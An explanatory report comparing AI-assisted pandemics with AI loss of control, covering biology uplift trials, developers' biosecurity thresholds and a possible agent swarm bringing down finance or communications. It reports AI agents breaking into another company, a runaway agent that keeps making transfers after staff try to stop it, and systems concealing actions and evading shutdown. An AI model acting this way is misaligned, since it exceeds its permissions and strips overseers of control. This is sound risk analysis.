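# AI-Assisted Pandemics and Loss of Control Compared as Routes to Mass-Casualty Catastrophe

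## What are the two pathways, and what counts as a mass-casualty catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to the deaths of very large numbers of people in more than one way. Researchers discuss AI-triggered nuclear war, for example, but most of the argument concerns two broad pathways, neither of which has happened. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described them as humans weaponising extremely powerful AI and humans losing control of it. The clearest case of weaponisation is a pandemic, in which people use AI to help them make a disease that spreads from person to person, and then release it. In the loss-of-control pathway, AI systems act without effective human direction and disable essential services, such as payments and communications, and people die because food, medicine or emergency help no longer reaches them.

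The two pathways are hard to compare, partly because the people who study them disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe, and even about whether a catastrophe must involve deaths.

### The terms

Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A criminal who has a chatbot write malicious software is misusing it, and the chatbot does what its user asked. Researchers use a separate term, uplift, for how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. If 20 out of 100 people finish a laboratory exercise with only an internet connection, and 30 out of 100 finish it with an AI system as well, the uplift is ten percentage points. The internet-only group is needed for comparison because much of what a chatbot can explain is already online.

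An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running programs or making payments. For example, an agent asked about a trip to Lisbon buys the ticket, whereas a chatbot only lists flights.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to produce, gives a small example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The term does not imply malice or even a mind. The report defines the relevant capabilities by what a system observably does, and makes no assumption about whether it experiences anything.

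Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their developers and operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop or reverse. For example, an agent with authority over a bank's accounts might keep making transfers after staff had tried to shut it off. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a misaligned system can still be under control. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned, but the researchers could switch it off at any time.

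### The pathways side by side

In the pandemic pathway, someone uses AI as a tool to cause harm intentionally. Loss of control is typically unintended, but Bengio and colleagues mention that a person might design or instruct an AI system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI. Intent matters in practice because a company can check who its customers are and cut off an attacker, but a failure that no one planned has no attacker to cut off.

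The two pathways also kill in different ways. Once a contagious disease is circulating, it spreads without further help from the attacker or the AI system, and its victims may live on continents the attacker never visited. When AI systems bring down services, people die indirectly, from losing what those services provided, and the death toll depends heavily on how long the outage lasts and what alternatives people have. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to the problem, describes AI systems controlling critical systems and diverting essential resources. It highlights how such damage spreads from one system to another and how efforts to contain it might fail.

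The two pathways also require different conditions. A deliberate pandemic requires someone who wants to cause one, an AI system that gives real help despite its safeguards, and the practical means to turn that help into a disease that spreads. Opinions differ on the last condition. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite think that equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the work still pose significant obstacles for novices (people with little or no relevant training).

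Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. The AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as concealing what it does, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop it. It must have a propensity to use those capabilities to undermine control. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The potential severity then depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid or a financial system rather than a shop's help desk), on the AI's access to the internet and other tools, and on its permissions, such as whether it can start financial transactions. People most clearly control the deployment condition, since banks and network operators decide what their AI agents are allowed to access, although competition pushes them to allow more.

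### How researchers classify them

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from the widespread use of AI. They place biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Their evidence stops in December 2025, so their judgement that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control predates the incidents of summer 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company.

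*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks more finely. It rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent, whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether one agent or many are involved, and whether the path to harm is linear. It rates biological misuse as intentional, human-caused and linear, meaning that each step leads to the next: someone develops a tool, a malicious person uses it, a release follows, and people fall ill and die. Precautions can be added at any step, from limiting the tool to reducing the severity of an outbreak.

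Chin divides loss of control into sudden and gradual kinds. In the sudden kind, a single extremely capable AI system carries out plans that end in catastrophe. The path is again linear, and the system need only be competent, so its intent may vary. The gradual kind involves many agents, nobody intends it, and its path is non-linear. Small failures in a tightly connected system set off others until the whole system fails, although each part may appear to work as designed. Chin's precedent is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one large sell order and to each other. US share prices collapsed, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, then recovered, all in less than half an hour. The switch to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years.

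Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning that the harm stays mostly with those directly involved, which seems plainly wrong for a contagious disease. The labels for intent and linearity are more useful. They also place a collapse of finance or communications caused by AI agents somewhere between sudden and gradual loss of control. The agents take harmful actions, as in sudden loss, but the damage spreads through a complex network of institutions, as in gradual loss. Chin's example of gradual loss is slower than both sudden loss and such a collapse, with AI displacing people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive.

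Other classification schemes have the same difficulty. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. They class cascading failures across connected infrastructure as systemic, so an infrastructure collapse that began with misaligned agents would belong in two categories. They acknowledge this kind of overlap, noting that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks researchers have catalogued do not fit neatly into any single category. The pandemic pathway also crosses categories in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The list treats weapons and cyberattacks as one risk and AI systems with dangerous capabilities as another, and the paper acknowledges that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

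### Why "loss of control" covers so much

"Loss of control" is a much looser label than "AI-assisted pandemic" because it describes a relation between people and machines without specifying how much harm results. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out a scale of three degrees based on severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). Deviation is low on both. Bounded loss of control is severe but people can still interrupt the consequences, while strict loss of control is severe and they cannot.

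Loss of control ranges from a deviation, such as one runaway agent that an engineer shuts down after an hour, to a world in which humans have permanently lost the power to decide their own future or no longer exist. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves the word "strict" for events of maximum damage that nobody can contain, notably extinction. It also notes that many writers define loss of control as AI systems being outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", which, read literally, includes the case where nobody is left to regain it.

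The term is also broad because people can lose control without any AI system resisting. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* separates active from passive scenarios. In active scenarios, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive ones, institutions hand over important decisions because they trust the results and their rivals are doing the same, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for people to oversee. Bengio and colleagues cover only the active form in their chapter on loss of control.

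The bounded degree of loss of control may matter most for mass casualties. If payments failed across a continent for a month before engineers restored them, the loss of control would be temporary, but a great many people could still die. Such an event might not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* found that the literature describes extinction scenarios less often than bounded ones, although extinction dominates the public argument. It suggests this is because extinction scenarios involve too many unknowns to make a clear story and because there may not be many ways for everyone to die.

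### Where the line for a catastrophe lies

Researchers who forecast these events need a catastrophe threshold, the number of deaths or amount of damage above which an event counts as catastrophic. Their thresholds differ widely, and some laws set still others.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of how large language models (the technology behind chatbots) might change biological risk, asked about a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters exchanged arguments and predictions over several months, used the highest threshold. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting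 Research Institute, which ran the tournament, it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all humans within five years. That is about 800 million people out of a world population of about 8 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since also used a far lower threshold. In its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing at least $100 billion in damage. A separate question kept the 10% threshold.

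| Source | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, lower threshold | At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | Before the end of 2050 |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | Per year |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
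| Hadshar | Over 10% of humanity (about 800 million) dead within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 |

The highest death threshold is 16 million times the lowest. The lowest, 50 deaths, includes transport accidents, which some respondents had in mind, while the highest, 800 million, excludes nearly everything in the historical record. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie, and the same toll today would fall far below the highest threshold. Their own definition of a catastrophe also mentions about 10% of the world's population, but it counts people affected, which is a much weaker condition than people killed.

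The word "or" makes even more difference to a comparison of the two pathways, because under a threshold of deaths or money, a financial collapse counts as a catastrophe even if hardly anyone dies. The Flash Crash killed nobody, but on paper it erased almost ten times the $100 billion that appears in both surveys. It is debatable whether a loss that reverses within half an hour counts as damage at all. The $100 billion is also equivalent to a million deaths in the expert survey, or $100,000 per death, but to only 50 deaths in the institute's, or $2 billion per death.

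Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm on their scale might not be equivalent, that experts may have focused on financial loss because it is easier to quantify, and that two experts rating the same risk may have pictured different routes to the threshold. An expert who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely could therefore have large financial losses in mind rather than deaths. The epidemic study counts only deaths, so its probabilities and those of the "or" surveys measure different things. Only the death criterion in these thresholds helps in comparing how many people each pathway would kill.

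The two sources also cover different causes. The epidemic study covers any human-caused epidemic, with or without AI. The tournament's forecasters were asked about catastrophes due to AI, and when they explained how AI might cause one, they named biological weapons as well as attacks on supply chains. The tournament's AI figure therefore covers more than loss of control.

### September 2026

The comparison was a matter for specialists until September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and published a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views, and alarm grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on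 superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

Within days the heads of the companies joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of "serious" risks, Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk of xAI pointed to his 2014 warning that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) described these statements as calls for a slowdown, and noted that they followed the resignation and the disclosure of cyberattacks that AI agents had carried out on their own. Some of the analysts ABC News interviewed thought that out-of-control AI systems could well kill millions if the industry failed to impose adequate safeguards, while others found the idea vague and far-fetched.

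On September 23 the Associated Press surveyed the scenarios in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), published by ABC News. For biological weapons, its reporters could draw on a report from the research organisation RAND that described the creation, delivery and spread of a new pathogen, with humans still overseeing and carrying out the attack. They could also cite a recent case in which Anthropic had blocked a request for help with research that might have made a virus more dangerous, but might also have been useful for vaccines. They had less material on extinction through misalignment. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, dismissed the companies' worst-case scenarios as "sci-fi", and Coxon had admitted that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey. A year earlier, Chin had complained that academic arguments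 for a sudden loss of control typically leave out the physical steps that would lead to catastrophe.

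## Does AI make it easier for people to cause a pandemic?

Causing a pandemic involves physical steps, and researchers have measured how much AI helps people with some of them. Beginners do far better on written biology problems when they use AI, but it made little measurable difference in the one large trial that put beginners into a real laboratory. That trial used models from mid-2025, however, and Anthropic now describes its newer models as able to give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon.

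### What a deliberate pandemic requires

Causing a pandemic deliberately takes motive, skill, materials and somewhere to work. A failure at any stage can end the attempt.

This last condition matters a great deal for AI because the chances of getting through each stage multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt has five independent stages and the attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all five is about 0.24%, or one in 400. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at every stage, each chance would rise to 42% and the overall chance to about 1.3%, more than five times as high. Modest help at every stage can therefore raise the overall chance a lot. But if the attacker has almost no chance at one stage and AI doesn't help with it, the overall chance stays close to zero no matter how much AI helps with the others.

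Few people have ever had both the motive and the skill to cause a pandemic, although many have wanted to kill indiscriminately and many thousands of scientists have relevant training.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most groups to carrying out a deadly biological attack. It had its own laboratories, members with scientific training and years to work, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The biological programme seems to have failed because of poor practical skill and bad organisation, since the cult had enough money and published information.

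The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 were sent by a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, whose skill came from a professional career. Neither this case nor Aum Shinrikyo's involved a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so both are only indirect evidence about pandemics. Still, they suggest that skill and organisation were the obstacles. AI could plausibly supply some of the skill, but it is less clear that it would have fixed Aum Shinrikyo's management problems.

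### Two ways AI could raise the risk

AI could increase the number of people capable of an attack, or it could make the worst possible attack worse.

The concern that AI will increase the number of people able to cause a pandemic is mainly about language models. A chatbot can explain a technical paper to someone who couldn't otherwise follow it, suggest why an experiment went wrong, and answer the same question repeatedly. A student normally gets that kind of help from a supervisor, who might get tired of the questions or become suspicious. If a chatbot can replace the supervisor, people who would never have got into a university laboratory could learn what people there know.

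The worst-case fear is that someone could use AI to design a disease more dangerous than any found in nature. This concern is mainly about biological design tools, which are specialised AI models trained on biological data. Scientists use them to predict how biological molecules behave and to propose new ones, for example as medicines. However, a design may not work in a living body, and someone still has to make and test it. People also generally need training to use these tools well, so on their own the tools help experts more than beginners.

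The two concerns are starting to merge, because an AI agent can operate a design tool for a user who couldn't do so alone. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that the combination may have capabilities that tests of either part alone would miss. It could make harmful work both more accessible and more sophisticated. So far, this is mostly a warning about what might happen. The public trials have tested people using language models, and they mainly provide evidence about how many people could do harmful work with AI's help.

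### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with practical work comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

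Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out how to do each task and which supplies to use. The staff who graded the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Almost everyone failed to complete all three of the trial's core tasks, which were part of a set of five. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four. The internet group's lead isn't meaningful either, because AI would have come out ahead if one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it.

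The AI group did better on other measures, with higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them.

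Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks from the trial in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from AI reducing success by a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half, though the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35). If 66 out of 1,000 novices finished those tasks with only the internet, about 87 would finish with AI, but the true number could be anywhere from 46 to 155. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

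Fewer participants completed the core tasks than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which left the trial too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed, but weak evidence against a doubling.

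The tasks were also easier in some ways than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and did each task separately rather than as part of one project. The nine who completed the core tasks had therefore not shown that they could produce a virus from start to finish on their own. The trial measured only a few of the stages whose chances are multiplied above.

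### Beginners at a computer

AI had a much larger effect on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity, none of which involved laboratory work. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

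Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure probably comes from a statistical model that weights and combines the tests, rather than from a simple ratio of average scores, because the paper describes a roughly fourfold rise on one test as the most extreme case. Even so, the gain was large and appeared on nearly all the tests.

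Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had the internet but no AI, and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, compares AI models with specialists on practical problems in virology laboratories. Some of its questions include images. Zhang and colleagues reported that the leading model of the time outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reported that by September 2026 its Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.58 on the test, while experts averaged 0.221. The experts' average is low because an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement in a list, with no partial credit.

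Earlier trials of written work found much less benefit from AI. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND compared attack plans by teams with and without chatbots and found no significant difference. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 that year, with 50 biology experts and 50 students, found small gains, also not statistically significant. The trials used different tasks, so their results don't establish a trend, but they are what one would expect if the models had gone from slightly useful to very useful between 2024 and 2025.

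### Why the results differ

Limited statistical power can explain some of the gap between the laboratory and computer results, since a larger laboratory trial might have found a clear benefit, but it probably can't explain all of it. Even a generous reading of the laboratory trial gives a smaller effect than a cautious reading of the computer trial. The top of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical laboratory task is 2.62, and the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' interval for the computer trial is 2.63. The two ratios measure different things, so the closeness of these numbers has no special meaning.

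The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in writing. A chatbot can describe healthy cells, but a beginner still has to recognise them. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

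But the details of the trial fit this explanation less well than the headline result does. Growing cells was supposed to be the task where tacit knowledge mattered, and more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Novices with AI struggled more with a task that depended on exact technical details, where the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group fell behind at only one of 22 stages, which was completing that task. Written instructions can convey exact details if they are correct, so the models' mistakes were part of what held the novices back, and better models would make fewer of them.

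Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier, which creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical skills outside a normal career, but not how often this happens, and chemistry takes different skills from keeping a virus or a cell alive. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money and people, is a counterexample. Still, Brent and McKelvey have a point that anyone who considers a model safe mainly because of tacit knowledge should test how long that knowledge takes to acquire. Eight weeks was enough for most participants to learn at least one skill that experts had expected to be hard.

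Novices were also not very good at using the models. In the computer study, the models working alone often scored higher than novices who had the same models to help them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the work included judging things by eye. Participants who used the models most heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the background to notice a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. A beginner may spend a week acting on bad advice that an expert might discard in seconds.

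Finally, a laboratory project succeeds only if many steps in a row go right. A model that gives correct advice nine times out of ten would do very well on a test, but over 20 steps that each depend on its advice, it would get everything right only about 12% of the time. A skilled user would catch some of the errors, but a novice would catch fewer.

### From mid-2025 to late 2026

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now old. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that, in testing before its November release, solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved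 organisations.

The null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how much today's models would help. It is more useful for showing what stood in the way, because some of those obstacles should shrink as models improve and others may not. Wrong technical details should become rarer. Agents that carry out long tasks need less skilful prompting, so a novice's inability to ask good questions should matter less. Novices will still lack manual skill, although a model that can identify what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment would help even there. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

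Developers are starting to test these obstacles directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the models still fall short in some areas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reviewed the tests in the technical report OpenAI published with its next model. One test, based on 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, has the model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete on its own. These tests are much closer to doing research than a multiple-choice exam is, but they are still simulations or questions about data,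 and the 2025 trial is a good reason not to assume that strong scores carry over to a physical laboratory.

Anthropic has published the most detailed findings about recent models' biological capabilities, and it uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind. The lower threshold roughly matches the worry that more people could carry out an attack, and the higher one matches the worry that the outcomes could be worse.

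In June 2026 Anthropic said it was treating Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold and judged it to be below the higher one. But it called its judgment about the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Two months later Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said that Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

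The September findings on Mythos 5.1 were similar. Anthropic admitted that it is difficult to be fully certain whether a model passes the lower threshold, so "treating" a model as past it is a precaution and doesn't show that the model has passed. The company was more confident about the higher threshold. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert in biology or chemistry rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. The flaws Anthropic listed were weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

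Outsiders have mostly agreed with the conclusion while criticising how Anthropic reached it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, agreed that the model probably does not reach the higher threshold. It also pointed out that the judgement rests on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had between two and ten times the model's resources, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

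OpenAI did let an outside group, SecureBio, test its newest model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found it highly capable in biology, with some scores higher and some lower than those of earlier models, and no distinct jump. Mythos 5.1 likewise scored about the same as Mythos 5 on the virology test. So not every new release brings a large gain in biology, at least on existing tests. That is mildly reassuring about the pace of change, but there is still a larger gap between these models and the ones in the 2025 trial. A laboratory trial of similar size with the newer models would settle much of the argument, but nobody appears to have published one.

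### Does help for trained people matter more?

A common objection to the two large 2026 studies is that they tested novices, who are so far from being able to cause a pandemic that even a great deal of help may not be enough. Someone with a biology degree or a few years in a laboratory is much closer, already has the practical skills, and can tell good advice from bad. On this view, AI will make trained people dangerous first, and trials on novices will reveal the danger too late.

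There is decent evidence that expertise helps people use AI well. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic fellows who had science backgrounds but were not specialists in the field produced plans that reviewers rated only marginally feasible, while the scenarios that experts developed with the model were rated largely feasible. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though neither gain was significant. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 on written plans with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully workable.

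In another Anthropic exercise, five PhD biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise was tiny and done in writing, but it suggests that a competent biologist with AI can do almost as well as a specialist when working outside their own field.

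The reply to the objection is that novices vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even very small gains for each novice could add up to a large total. Trained biologists also have less to learn from a chatbot, and those with the skill to cause a pandemic have almost never wanted to.

Whether AI adds more risk through novices or through trained attackers depends on how many of each there are and how much it raises their chances of success. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose AI raises a trained attacker's chance from 10% to 20% and a novice's from 0.001% to 0.01%. The novice's chance rises tenfold and the trained attacker's only doubles, but AI adds an average of 0.1 successful attacks per trained attacker and only 0.09 per 1,000 novices. With these numbers, novices add more risk only if they outnumber trained attackers by more than about 1,100 to one.

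The answer is less clear for states, which can hire trained people and order them to work. According to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. AI could speed these up. But a state has a strong reason not to start a pandemic, because the disease would reach its own population too.

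The objection seems right about which people to test next. The most worrying group may be the many people with a science degree and some laboratory experience, who fall between complete beginners and leading specialists. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns this group. The public trials with trained people have tested written work. Researchers would learn more about the risk from a laboratory trial with biology graduates than from another one with beginners.

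### The requests that Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some evidence of what people ask AI models for. It lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report describes five cases in which researchers used the company's models for work that could help someone develop biological weapons, and Anthropic banned accounts in response. None of the cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

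It is hard to know how many of these people meant any harm because, as Anthropic explained in August, legitimate medical research can look a lot like weapons research. Scientists developing the blood pressure drug captopril, for instance, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can therefore present a dangerous project as ordinary science. The five cases show that people with scientific interests are asking AI for help with worrying work, which fits the view that trained users deserve more attention, but they do not show that anyone was trying to start a pandemic.

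## How could AI systems outside human control bring down finance or communications?

Payments and phone networks could fail without anyone intending it, because much of the software behind them already acts faster than people can follow, and companies have begun giving AI agents more of the work.

A failure of this kind could start in three ways. A swarm (a large number of AI agents that work together or share information) could spread to computers outside its developers' control and stay there. Trading, payment or network agents at many firms could react to one another and turn a small shock into a large one, even if no agent is malicious. Or a fault at one AI supplier could disable the many organisations that rely on it. The swarm gets most of the publicity but has not happened on nearly the scale people fear, whereas ordinary software has already caused failures of the other two kinds.

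### A swarm that spreads and persists

The closest familiar parallel to such a swarm is a botnet, a collection of hijacked devices controlled remotely. According to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Mirai botnet took over more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and had more than 600,000 at its peak that November. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that together had infected over three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The botnets' operators sold access to other criminals. Botnets are usually used for a crude attack in which all the devices send traffic to one website until ordinary users can't get through.

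An ordinary botnet only follows its operators' instructions, so police can often disable it by seizing the computers that send them. A swarm of AI agents might have no such computers to seize, since each agent could work out its own next step. If copies were running on many machines, switching off one machine would do little to stop the swarm.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had this attack in mind when he wrote "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on September 12, 2026 and quoted at length in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet" by building a botnet that would be hard to remove. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and thought it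 could keep growing as AI improved.

Amodei's claim is about what a swarm could be capable of, and he did not predict that one would do it. His window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to check his claim. His figure is in dollars, and he gave no estimate of deaths.

### What security specialists make of the warning

Many security specialists thought Amodei had exaggerated. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports their objections and some support for him. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet runs across many separate networks and technologies. A weakness in one make of equipment doesn't give an attacker access to a company that uses a different make. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, which Amodei had not explained. Greg Notch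 of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched".

Money is another obstacle. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that hijacked cameras cost a botnet's owner almost nothing to run, while AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can watch what the agents do and cut them off. No provider can do that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but somebody still has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". In the Associated Press report *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun went further, calling the idea of a model popping up all over the world completely unrealistic because the best models need massive data centres and few places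 can host them.

The best reply to the objection about separate networks came from Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel, who told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Two companies with entirely different networks can still install updates from the same firm. So the objection seems right about "the entire internet" but much weaker against the estimate of damage. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, a software company, added that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", since thousands of agents making passable decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

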